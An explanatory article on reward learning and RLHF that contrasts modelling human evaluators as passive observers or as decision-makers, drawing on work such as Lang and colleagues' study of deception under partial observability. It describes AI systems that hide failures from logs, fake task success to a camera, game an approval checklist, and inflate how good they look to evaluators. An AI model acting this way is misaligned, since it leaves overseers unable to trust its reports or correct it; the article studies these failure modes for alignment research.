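# Modelling human evaluators as passive observers or as decision-makers in reward learning

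## How an AI learns a reward from human judgements

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from what they say and do, and acts on it. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of an AI's behaviour and say which they prefer, and the AI learns to behave in ways that score well by those preferences. Any such method needs a model of the human, because a judgement is evidence of what someone wants only if we assume something about how people's wants lead to their judgements. One common model treats the evaluator, the person whose ratings or comparisons train the AI, as a passive observer. This observer takes no later action, rates sincerely, and interprets the same evidence the same way whatever the AI has learned. An alternative model treats the evaluator as a decision-maker, whose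 later choices depend on what they believe and affect the outcome.

Both models use the same basic mathematics, and a toy example is enough to introduce it.

### An assistant that installs software

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that installs software on a user's machine. The user wants the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and, if possible, CUDA, a toolkit that lets programs run calculations on that card. CUDA needs the drivers first, and even with them its installation succeeds only with probability *p*.

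At each moment the machine is in some *state*: untouched, drivers installed, CUDA installed, CUDA failed, or job finished. In each state the assistant picks an *action*: install the drivers, install CUDA, or stop. A run from start to finish passes through a sequence of states, called a trajectory and written $s$. The *reward* $R$ is a number attached to each state, and it measures how much the user values or dislikes getting there. Lang and colleagues set it at 1 for installed drivers, 10 for a working CUDA, −5 for a failed installation and 0 for everything else. The *return* $G$ is the total over the whole trajectory:

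$$G(s) = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Here $\gamma = 1$, so the return is the sum of the rewards.

| What happens | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops at once | none | 0 |
| It tries CUDA without the drivers and fails | −5 | −5 |
| It installs the drivers and stops | 1 | 1 |
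| It installs the drivers, then CUDA fails | 1 − 5 | −4 |
| It installs the drivers, then CUDA works | 1 + 10 | 11 |

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy's return can vary because the assistant cannot control whether CUDA installs properly, so $J$ denotes its average return. The policy "drivers, then CUDA" earns 11 with probability *p* and −4 otherwise, so $J = 11p - 4(1-p) = 15p - 4$. The cautious policy "drivers, then stop" always earns 1. Trying CUDA is therefore better when *p* is above one third. At *p* = ½, it averages 3.5.

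If the reward table is known, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error search for behaviour that earns a high return. But users don't know that a failed installation is worth −5 to them, and for most interesting tasks no programmer could write the numbers down either. People can usually look at two runs, though, and say which one they would rather have had.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

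RLHF builds on that ability. Researchers had tried learning from human rankings for years on small problems, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to deep neural networks. Their method is a loop:

1. The current policy acts in its environment and produces trajectories.
2. The system picks pairs of short segments from those trajectories and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal, or declares them impossible to compare. The system stores every answer except the last kind.
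3. A second network, the reward model, adjusts its estimate of the reward until the choices it predicts match the recorded ones as well as possible.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the reward model's score standing in for the real reward.

These steps run concurrently, so the policy keeps producing new segments for people to judge as it improves. In the software example, the person might see one run that ends with CUDA working and another that ends in an error. After enough such choices, the reward model should score the first kind of ending higher.

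A policy may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to grade, so a reward model learns to imitate their judgements and grades the practice instead. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 human comparisons, it did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on some Atari games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. The same team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

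The researchers also found that human comparisons need to be collected throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start and then trained the policy against a frozen reward model, the policy reached situations that the comparisons had not covered. On Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, so the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and rallies became extremely long.

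Researchers then applied the method to language models, where people typically compare two replies to the same prompt. In a 2024 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 33), the researcher Scott Emmons called RLHF one of the main mechanisms for fine-tuning models, and named ChatGPT and Llama among the models fine-tuned with it.

### How likely is the person to pick the better one?

Step 3 hides an assumption. To predict choices, the reward model needs a rule that leads from returns to choices, and the rule has to allow for mistakes, since people asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer. The usual rule makes the evaluator *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better options more often than worse ones, and errors become rarer as the difference in value grows. In symbols, the probability of preferring trajectory $s$ to trajectory $s'$ is

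$$P(s \succ s') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s) - G(s'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. They choose at random when $\beta = 0$, and their error rate approaches zero as $\beta$ grows.

If two trajectories' returns differ by 2 and $\beta = 1$, then $\sigma(2) = 1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$, so the evaluator picks the better trajectory about 88 times in 100. A difference of 0 gives 50 in 100. A difference of 5, as between stopping after the drivers (return 1) and a failed CUDA installation (return −4), gives more than 99. This is called the Bradley-Terry model. The Elo system in chess is closely related and uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

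Training adjusts the reward model's estimated returns to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. The penalty is about 0.13 if that probability was 88%, and about 2.1 if it was 12%.

Real people do not follow the formula exactly. Christiano and colleagues found it useful to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. This assumption can greatly change the reward gap a learner infers. Suppose the true gap is 15, as between a working and a failed CUDA installation, and $\beta = 1$. The plain formula predicts practically no errors. Someone who answers at random 10% of the time will be wrong in 5% of cases, and a learner using the plain formula would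 infer a gap of about 2.9 from that error rate. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality is false in practice but use it as a generous assumption. They expect that if training goes wrong with an evaluator this orderly, it will go at least as badly with a real one.

### What perfect feedback would reveal

Suppose the formula holds exactly, the evaluator sees everything that happens on the machine, and there are enough comparisons for the observed frequencies to settle at the true probabilities. How much could an AI then learn about what the person wants?

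Nearly everything it needs. The sigmoid never gives the same output for two different inputs, so one can run it backwards:

$$G(s) - G(s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P(s \succ s')}{1 - P(s \succ s')}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a preference frequency of 88% implies a difference in return of 2. Any trajectory can serve as a reference, such as the one where the assistant stops at once. Comparing each of the others with it gives their returns relative to the reference. The reference's own return remains unknown, so the choice probabilities determine $G$ up to an additive constant.

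That constant doesn't change the ranking of policies. Every run of every policy produces exactly one trajectory, so adding 100 to all returns adds 100 to every policy's average return. At *p* = ½, the learner would estimate the average return of "drivers, then CUDA" as 103.5 instead of 3.5 and that of "drivers, then stop" as 101 instead of 1, but would still choose the first. If $\beta$ is unknown, the learner recovers only $\beta G$, which multiplies every return by the same factor and also leaves the ranking unchanged. Boltzmann-rational comparisons therefore determine which policy is best under full observation.

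The result goes back to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which works out, for many kinds of data, which reward functions are indistinguishable given the data. The paper assigns rewards to steps between states, and in that setting the reward can remain partly undetermined even when the return is known. For example, adding 5 to the reward when the assistant reaches the state "drivers installed" and subtracting 5 when it leaves changes no total. In general, one can add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that has the same value at all starting states (and is zero at states where the run has ended). Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for a constant. This is called potential shaping, and it never changes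 which policy is best.

A stranger consequence of their analysis is that the evaluator's mistakes help the assistant learn the reward. An evaluator who never erred would reveal only the order of the trajectories, with working CUDA above drivers alone and drivers alone above a failed CUDA. That order is the same if a working CUDA run is worth 2 instead of 11. But at *p* = ½, trying CUDA would then average −1, and the assistant should stop after the drivers. Deciding whether a gamble is worth taking therefore requires knowing how large the differences between outcomes are, which the assistant can infer from the Boltzmann evaluator's error rates because they depend on those differences.

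This makes the guarantee rather fragile, because it depends on the exact shape of the noise. It also needs unlimited data, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human data is unlikely to fit the assumed process perfectly. Comparisons do not determine the reward for steps that cannot occur in the training environment, so a policy that takes those steps in another environment is relying on guesswork. More data or a better noise model might reduce several of these ordinary statistical problems, but the assumption that the evaluator sees everything is a different kind of problem.

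### Seeing a log instead of the machine

The user in the example reads a log rather than inspecting the machine's memory. For each state, the log shows a line confirming the drivers, a line confirming CUDA, an error message, or nothing. Whatever the log shows for a state, even nothing, is the evaluator's *observation*, written $o$, and a trajectory produces a sequence of observations.

Each of the five trajectories in the table leaves a different log, so a careful reader could work out from the log exactly what happened. This is no longer true if the assistant has one more command, which installs CUDA while suppressing any error message. If the log then confirms the drivers and shows nothing after that, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA and failed. This is *partial observability*, meaning that the observations are not enough to identify the true state.

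In practice, evaluators sometimes judge behaviour they can only partly see. Lang and colleagues point to ChatGPT's web browsing, where users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down without having seen the pages that the model read. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the 2017 work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it. The researchers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. In the same project, Christiano and colleagues removed the standard robotics tasks' penalty for large joint torques from the reward, because nobody can see torques in a video clip. Removing the penalty is reasonable for a benchmark, but it doesn't help a person who cares about what they cannot see.

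An evaluator who reads an ambiguous log has to infer what happened. Their *belief* is a probability distribution over the trajectories that might have happened, given what they observed, and the belief map, $B(s \mid o)$, is the rule that takes observations to beliefs. On reading the silent log, one person might put 80% on "stopped after the drivers" and 20% on "failed out of sight". The definition requires only that the probabilities add up to 1, so a belief need not be sensible. An ideal reasoner would use Bayes' rule, starting from what they know about how installations go, what the log records, and which policies the assistant might be following. The assistant's possible policies are easy to overlook, but two people who read the same log and know the same facts about the software can still disagree about what happened because one expects the assistant to be candid and the other doesn't.

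In Christiano and colleagues' set-up, the human only states preferences. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a human who also takes actions, which help determine the reward. The set-ups differ in whether a user who has read the log and formed a belief about the machine only scores what they saw or also acts on it.

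## What makes an evaluator passive or active

A user who acts on the log is clearly more than an observer. But the passive model also assumes something about why the user gives a particular rating and how they read the log, so it rests on three separate conditions:

- *No later action*: nothing the human does after observing changes the outcome that they are rating.
- *Sincere rating*: the feedback reports how good the outcome seems, and the human does not choose it for its effect on training.
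- *Fixed belief map*: the human reads the same observations the same way whatever policy the AI has learned.

These labels are a way of organising the question, and the research literature has no standard definition based on them. The conditions are worth separating because any one can fail while the others hold.

### How each condition can fail alone

Suppose the user has a clean-up tool that repairs a failed CUDA installation. Running it takes time worth half a point to the user and recovers the 5 points lost to the failure. The tool is worth running whenever the user puts the chance of a failure above 10%, since 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Suppose CUDA then fails after the drivers are installed, and the log shows nothing. A user who estimates a 20% chance of failure from the log runs the tool, which raises the return from −4 to 0.5, while a user who estimates 5% doesn't run it, and the return stays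 at −4. The assistant did the same thing in both cases. Both users may rate it honestly and never change how they interpret a log, but their next action changes the return, so the condition *no later action* fails.

Sincerity can fail without any such tool. A user might compare two old logs, one from a run that stopped after the drivers (return 1) and one from a run where CUDA then failed with an error message (return −4). The user prefers the first outcome, but has noticed that the assistant is getting too cautious. When CUDA works half the time, trying it has an average return of 3.5, so the user marks the failed run as better, hoping to encourage the assistant. Under the Boltzmann formula that answer would be a very rare mistake, and a learner that takes it at face value will conclude that failed installations are not so bad. The user has read both logs correctly and cannot change either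 run, but their answer does not report how good the runs seemed to them.

The belief map can change even if a user only rates, and rates honestly. Suppose that after installing the drivers, the assistant tries the quiet CUDA command in a fraction $q$ of runs and stops in the rest. The command fails half the time. A silent log then comes either from stopping, with probability $1-q$, or from a hidden failure, with probability $q/2$, and Bayes' rule gives

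$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{q/2}{(1-q) + q/2} = \frac{q}{2-q}.$$

At $q = 1/3$ the probability is 20%. If further training raises $q$ to 0.8, the probability rises to 67% and the average return behind a silent log falls from 0 to about −2.3. A user who keeps track of the assistant's habits will therefore rate the same log lower than before, while a user with a fixed belief map will still rate it at 0.

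To keep track, an evaluator needs to know the AI's policy. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows how the environment works and which fixed policy the AI follows can form calibrated beliefs, even if the AI hides information. Beliefs are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the things believed are true. If the AI's policy changes between rounds, knowing its initial policy and the rule by which it changes is enough. In the example, the user needs to know $q$, because a belief map calibrated for one value of $q$ is miscalibrated for any other.

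### A thumbs-up is also a choice

None of the three conditions forbids the evaluator to choose. A rating is itself a choice, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model many kinds of human feedback that way. Their recipe needs two ingredients. One is the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person chose from. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which matches each option to something the robot could do, because a click or a sentence has no return of its own. In the simplest version, where each option corresponds to a single trajectory, the probability that the person picks option $c$ is

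$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta G(\psi(c'))}}.$$

With two options, this is the same sigmoid rule that RLHF uses for comparisons. When someone compares two trajectories, the options are those trajectories, and the grounding maps each one to itself. When someone demonstrates a task, the options are all the trajectories they could have demonstrated. This set is implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong set.

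In this model of a thumbs rating, +1 stands for what the robot did and −1 for what the person had expected it to do. Suppose the assistant installs the drivers and stops, for a return of 1. With $\beta = 1$, a user who expected it to do nothing (return 0) gives a thumbs-up with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. A user who expected a working CUDA (return 11) almost never does. Two people who want the same things can therefore give the same run opposite ratings, so inferring their reward function requires knowing what they expected as well as what they clicked.

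By this account, the user who clicks the thumbs-up has made an approximately rational choice. But the run is already over, and the click only adds an entry to the dataset. Training on that entry, like training on any feedback, may change what the assistant does in later runs, but it does not change the run that the user rated. The user is still a passive evaluator as long as they didn't click in order to steer the training.

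The formalism also covers people who change the outcome. A person who pushes a robot's arm away alters its motion, and Jeon and colleagues argue that the robot should also treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. Since the same formula applies to the push and the thumbs-up, we can't use it to tell whether someone is a passive observer or a decision-maker. To tell that, we have to look at what the choice does to the world and why the person made it.

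### From watching a person to sharing a task

The decision-maker model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward someone is pursuing from their actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The human and the robot both act and receive the same reward, set by the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function at the start. The human therefore has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot, unlike a person who ignores it.

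*AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains assistants using assistance games, describes the human in RLHF as a source of feedback from outside the environment. In an assistance game, the human is another agent acting inside the environment.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020; explained by Rohin Shah on the podcast TalkRL) describes how assistance and reward learning relate. In the paper, a reward learner works in two steps. It first interacts with the human and forms a guess about the reward function, usually a probability distribution over several candidates. It then passes that guess to a second module, which acts to earn as much reward as possible on average across the candidates. Learning is over by that point, and the second module cannot ask the human anything.

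An assistance system uses one policy both to learn the reward and to act. It treats the true reward as an unknown that influences how the human behaves, and it learns about it whenever that would help it do better later. Shah and colleagues prove that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance, which they call two-phase communicative assistance. "Communicative" means roughly that the human's role is to convey information, and "two-phase" means that the communication finishes before the robot starts to act.

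Those restrictions amount to imposing *no later action*, because the human cannot act once the robot starts working. They do not guarantee sincere ratings, since someone answering questions in advance can still choose answers to influence the robot.

If we lift the restrictions, the best policy can do things that a two-step reward learner cannot. The paper describes three.

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three use the same crust. So it makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her which filling she wants and finishes the pie. This plan depends on an answer that the robot does not have when it starts. A reward learner that had to settle on what Alice wants before baking would have to guess the filling, and it would be right a third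 of the time if all three were equally likely.

An assistance system can also ask only questions that matter for its plans. A household robot designed only to learn the reward function might sensibly ask when Alice likes to eat dinner, but it might also ask where she would prefer to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Her answer is part of her reward function, though the robot will almost certainly never need it. A system that plans while it learns can put off the question until an alien arrival seems likely.

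A robot can also learn from what people do while it is helping them. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A reward learner, by contrast, could watch someone make an entire pie and then help the next time.

These results compare ideal agents, and Shah says that the paper doesn't address how to build one. He also distinguishes how people train a system from how it behaves once trained. RLHF is a training method, and he thinks it could produce a system that behaves like an assistant in the paper's sense. A chatbot that asks a clarifying question halfway through a task therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, even if it learned to ask from human ratings. But we can't tell how a system will treat its users just from the fact that its developers used RLHF.

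### The argument for the passive model

If assistance games can represent more, why model the evaluator as passive at all? The main reason is that it makes the problem much simpler. With the three conditions as premises, the argument goes as follows:

1. The evaluator takes no later action, so the return of a run depends only on what happened in the run.
2. The evaluator rates sincerely, so apart from random error their feedback depends only on how good the run seems to them.
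3. The evaluator's belief map is fixed, so how good the run seems depends only on what they want and what they observed.
4. Therefore a learner can treat the evaluator as a measuring instrument. It can infer the reward from the readings and then search for the best policy without modelling a second player.

The conclusion does not establish whether the instrument is accurate. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is still a fixed instrument, and so is a user who always takes an empty log to mean that nothing went wrong.

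The premises are plausible for Christiano and colleagues' experiments, since nothing the contractors did afterwards could change the score in a clip, and they had little reason to steer the training. The fixed belief map is a stronger assumption, because people kept comparing clips while the policy changed. This hardly matters when a simulated robot is in plain view, but it matters more when the evaluator has to infer what happened, and when the right inference depends on what the AI has learned to do.

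### Folding the human into the environment

A bolder argument is meant to work without the premises. On this view, the human does act, but to the AI, a human with a fixed policy is just another part of the world that responds predictably, like a thermostat. So we can treat the human as part of the environment and return to a single-agent problem.

For a fixed human policy, this is correct. Let $\pi_H(h \mid x)$ be the probability that the human takes action $h$ in situation $x$, where $x$ includes the state of the machine, what the human wants and everything they have seen so far. Let $T(x' \mid x, a, h)$ be the probability that situation $x'$ follows when the AI takes action $a$ and the human takes action $h$. The folded environment averages over the human's actions:

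$$T_{\text{fold}}(x' \mid x, a) = \sum_h \pi_H(h \mid x)\, T(x' \mid x, a, h).$$

Every AI policy produces each sequence of situations with the same probability in the folded environment as it did with the human present. If we also average the rewards over the human's actions, every policy earns the same average return as before, so the best policy is the same. The AI still can't see everything in $x$, notably what the human wants, so it faces a single-agent problem with hidden information, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

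A human who can be folded into the environment is not necessarily a passive observer. For example, a user who always runs the clean-up tool after a silent log has a fixed policy, but their action still changes the return. Folding the user in makes that effect part of the environment, where the AI can plan around it or exploit it.

The argument breaks down when the human's policy depends on the AI's. Suppose half of the assistant's jobs require only the drivers, and the other half also require CUDA, which installs successfully half the time. The assistant can use the ordinary command or the quiet one, which differ only in what the log shows after a failure. The user always cleans up after an error message. After a silent log, they can either clean up just in case or leave the machine alone. The average return per job is then:

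| | User cleans up after silence | User leaves the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command | 3.125 | 3.375 |
| Quiet command | 3.125 | 2.25 |

If the assistant uses the quiet command, a third of silent logs hide a failure, so a well-informed user cleans up after every silent log. If we treat this user's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment, both commands earn an average of 3.125, and the assistant has no reason to switch. But if the assistant did switch, the real user would learn that silent logs no longer hide failures and stop cleaning up needlessly, which would raise the average to 3.375.

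The calculation misses this gain because it holds the user's behaviour constant while varying the assistant's. With a responsive human, $\pi_H(h \mid x)$ becomes $\pi_H(h \mid x, \pi_A)$, where $\pi_A$ is the AI's policy. The transition probabilities then depend on the policy we are evaluating, which they don't in an ordinary environment.

The reduction can often be extended to users who learn about a policy from evidence, by modelling how they learn as well. If we know how the user updates their beliefs, and we treat all the jobs together as one long problem, then the user is again a fixed function of what they have seen. But RLHF normally scores each reply or run separately, so it leaves out the user's learning between jobs. The extension also doesn't cover a user who reads in the release notes that the new version no longer hides errors, because they respond to the policy before it has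 taken any action.

Folding the human into the environment can be worse than giving no help if the assistant has the wrong model of that human. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies an assistant that helps someone choose between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines, while that person is still learning which one pays best. In experiments with simulated humans, assistants trained with the correct model of the learner improved the results of all four kinds of suboptimal learner. Assistants that assumed the human already knew the best option and chose it, apart from occasional mistakes, sometimes left the human worse off than with no help. Each simulated human followed a fixed learning rule, so the assistant could in principle treat the human as part of the environment, but it had to have the right rule.

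*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports that, in the same kind of problem, a human and a robot can learn as well as is theoretically possible if the human uses their choices purely as signals. But performance can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes those signals by a different rule from the one the human used to encode them. A sensible human would choose an encoding rule based on how they expect the robot to decode the signals, and a model with a fixed human leaves that out.

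In the recent paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. They define "assistance regret" as the gap between what the pair earned and what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. By a measure of this kind, the assistant that sticks with the quiet command loses 0.25 points per job, or 250 points over 1,000 jobs, although it loses nothing when measured only against the best reply to a user who always cleans up.

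### Four hard cases

Real evaluators often meet some of the conditions and not others.

| Evaluator | No later action | Sincere rating | Fixed belief map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid comparer | Holds | Usually holds | Holds for short periods |
| A user who rates advice before following it | Fails if the return includes the results | Usually holds | May change with experience |
| A manager who approves a deployment | Fails | Uncertain | Likely to change |
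| A person with an off-switch | Fails | Uncertain | Likely to change |

A rater paid to compare two answers to somebody else's question is the closest to a passive observer, because they will never use either answer. A careless rater gives noisier comparisons but is still passive. However, a bonus for agreeing with other raters gives a rater reason to report what the others will probably say instead of what they themselves think. A rater who compares answers from the same model for months may also learn its habits, for instance that it sounds most confident when it is guessing, and will then read confident answers differently than they did in their first week.

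Whether a user who rates advice before following it counts as passive or active depends on what the return is supposed to measure. Suppose the assistant reports that CUDA works and recommends starting a long computation overnight. The user gives a thumbs-up and starts it. If the return covers only the quality of the written advice, nothing the user does later can change it. But if the return includes whether the computation finishes, the user's decision to start it is part of the outcome, and the rating is a forecast that partly concerns the user's own next action. This user is both a source of data and a decision-maker. If the computation crashes overnight, a system that learns only from the thumbs-up gets no information about the crash.

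A manager's approval is an action because it puts the system into use. If the developers also train on the approvals, they serve as feedback too, and the manager may refuse an adequate system to push the developers towards a better one. A manager who learns that a team has been tuning its systems to look good in test reports will probably read the next report with more suspicion. Some managers follow a checklist and approve anything that scores above 90%. Their policy is fixed, so we can model them as part of the environment without error. They are still not passive observers, and a system that aims for approval has an incentive to score above 90% by any means the checklist overlooks.

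The person with an off-switch changes the outcome most directly. In Jeon and colleagues' model, pressing the switch stands for what the robot has done so far followed by no further action, and leaving it alone stands for whatever the robot was going to do. Suppose the assistant is about to install CUDA without the drivers, for a return of −5, and switching it off leaves the machine untouched, for a return of 0. With a gap of 5, the person is almost certain to press the switch, and the assistant can infer from the press that its plan was bad.

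This inference assumes that the person knew what the assistant was about to do. Someone who sees only a log has to guess, and the guess depends on how much they trust this assistant. They may stop a good run or let a bad one continue, and either way the assistant would draw the wrong conclusion. Past work on the off-switch assumed that both the person and the assistant could see the whole state. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley dissertation, finds that partial observability makes it harder to design an assistant that will let people switch it off.

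## The evaluator who only watches and rates

Lang and colleagues, whose paper supplied the software example, give the fullest formal treatment of a passive evaluator. They keep the conditions for ordinary RLHF as favourable as possible, except that the evaluator reads a log instead of seeing the machine's states. If the same evaluator could see those states, the resulting comparisons would determine the best policy, so any failure in the model comes from the missing information.

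### A user who compares logs

In this model the assistant sees the whole state of the machine and the user sees only the log. To compare two runs, the user reads both logs, works out the average return of each one under their beliefs, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. The average return behind a log $o$ is

$$(B \cdot G)(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

and the probability of preferring log $o$ to log $o'$ is

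$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[(B \cdot G)(o) - (B \cdot G)(o')]\big).$$

Suppose a log confirms that the drivers were installed and then shows nothing more. A user who thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation stopped after the drivers (return 1) and a 20% chance that CUDA failed without the log showing it (return −4) values that log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.

This user meets all three conditions for a passive observer:

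- *No later action* holds because only the assistant acts, so the return is already settled when the user reads the log. *RLHS* (2025), which studies what people do after talking to an AI, criticises the model for this, because it leaves out any effect on the user once the interaction ends.
- *Sincere rating* holds because the formula contains nothing except expected returns.
- *Fixed belief map* holds because $B(s \mid o)$ does not depend on the assistant's policy. The user may have reached $B$ by Bayes' rule, starting from a guess about which policies are likely, but that guess stays the same while training changes the assistant.

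The model also makes deception harder by having the log depend only on the state of the machine, so the assistant cannot write "CUDA installed successfully" when the installation failed. Lang and colleagues do not model cases like their example of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them of gains. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses a broader version in which the observation can depend on the whole record of states and actions. It also treats an evaluator who lacks the time to check everything as having a partial observation.

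Limited reasoning might be modelled in the same way. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons gave the AXRP host Daniel Filan the example of a chess program that can examine ten times as many positions as its opponent. In a sense, the program sees the value of positions that the opponent's search cannot reach. Limited reasoning was a motivation for the work, but the theorems do not cover it.

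### What ordinary RLHF learns from the logs

The learner in this model is an ordinary RLHF system, so it assumes that the user saw everything. It looks for a return function $\tilde G$ that explains the user's choices between runs $s$ and $s'$ by the usual rule:

$$P(s \succ s') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\tilde G(s) - \tilde G(s')]\big).$$

In fact the choices came from the user's reading of the logs $O(s)$ and $O(s')$. With unlimited comparisons, the learner knows the choice probabilities exactly. Setting the two formulas equal and inverting the sigmoid gives

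$$\tilde G(s) - \tilde G(s') = (B \cdot G)(O(s)) - (B \cdot G)(O(s')).$$

If we hold $s'$ fixed as a reference, everything that depends on it is a constant. Up to that constant, the learner has inferred the *observation return*,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = (B \cdot G)(O(s)),$$

which is the return that the user expects after reading the log of run $s$. A hidden failure has a true return of −4, but for the user above its observation return is 0, the same as for every other run that leaves that log.

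Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average observation return:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big].$$

The true objective $J$ weights the return of each run by how often that run happens. Rearranging the sum shows that $J_{\text{obs}}$ weights the same returns by how strongly the user believes, on average, that each run happened. A policy can therefore raise $J_{\text{obs}}$ by making good runs more common or by making the user believe they are.

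The derivation assumes deterministic observations, so a given run always leaves the same log, though several runs may share one. The algebra fails if logs are random. Suppose a run leaves one of two logs with equal probability, and the user values the first the same as some reference log and the second 4 points more. With $\beta = 1$, the user prefers the run to the reference 50% of the time after reading the first log and 98% of the time after reading the second, or about 74% overall. A learner that inverts the sigmoid would infer a gap of about 1.05, although the average gap is 2.

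Unlimited data is the less realistic assumption, and dropping it could help or hurt. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) compares this situation to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model trains on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. Researchers hope that the capable model's inductive biases, which determine how it generalises beyond its data, will lead it to the true return anyway. That could happen for runs the comparisons do not cover. But where the user has compared hidden failures with other runs many times, a model that learned the true return would predict the recorded choices badly, and training would push it back towards $G_{\text{obs}}$.

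### Two ways to look better

The difference between $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$ can go in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each run:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

For the user who values the silent log at 0, a hidden failure has an overestimation error of 4, and stopping after the drivers has an underestimation error of 1. $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ are the averages of these two errors over the runs that a policy $\pi$ produces. An increase in either average misleads the user, and a decrease informs them.

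A policy $\pi$ shows either failure mode relative to a reference policy, which in the main result is the policy $\pi^*$ that is truly best for the user.

*Deceptive inflation* means that the user overestimates $\pi$ by more, and that $\pi$ looks better:

$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*).$$

*Overjustification* means that the user underestimates $\pi$ by less, and that $\pi$ is truly worse:

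$$\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi^*) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi^*).$$

Emmons illustrated both to Filan with his childhood chores. When his parents told him to clean the house, he could sweep the dirt under the couch, so that they thought the house was cleaner than it was. Or he could carry the broom through the living room on every trip, so that they saw him working. That route took longer and interrupted their television, but it corrected any suspicion that he was slacking. (Whether showing your work is really a waste depends on what the other person could do with the information, and a passive evaluator can do nothing with it.)

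Whether an assistant counts as deceptive depends a good deal on the reference policy. If we compared the assistant with one that taught us as much as possible, nearly everything would count as deceptive. In Emmons's example, an assistant that reads a phone book aloud teaches you the name on page 79. An assistant that does nothing leaves you ignorant of that name, but hardly anyone would call it a deceiver. The definitions avoid this problem by counting only errors about the return and by comparing against a policy that does the task well.

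Filan pointed out a drawback of this definition. If the best policy happens to teach the user a great deal as a by-product, a policy that teaches them less could count as deceptive. Emmons replied that the team had considered letting people choose any reference policy, but decided against it because the choice could change the definition's meaning too much.

### Why at least one of them must happen

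The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, concerns deterministic observations and a learner that has inferred $G_{\text{obs}}$ from unlimited data. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

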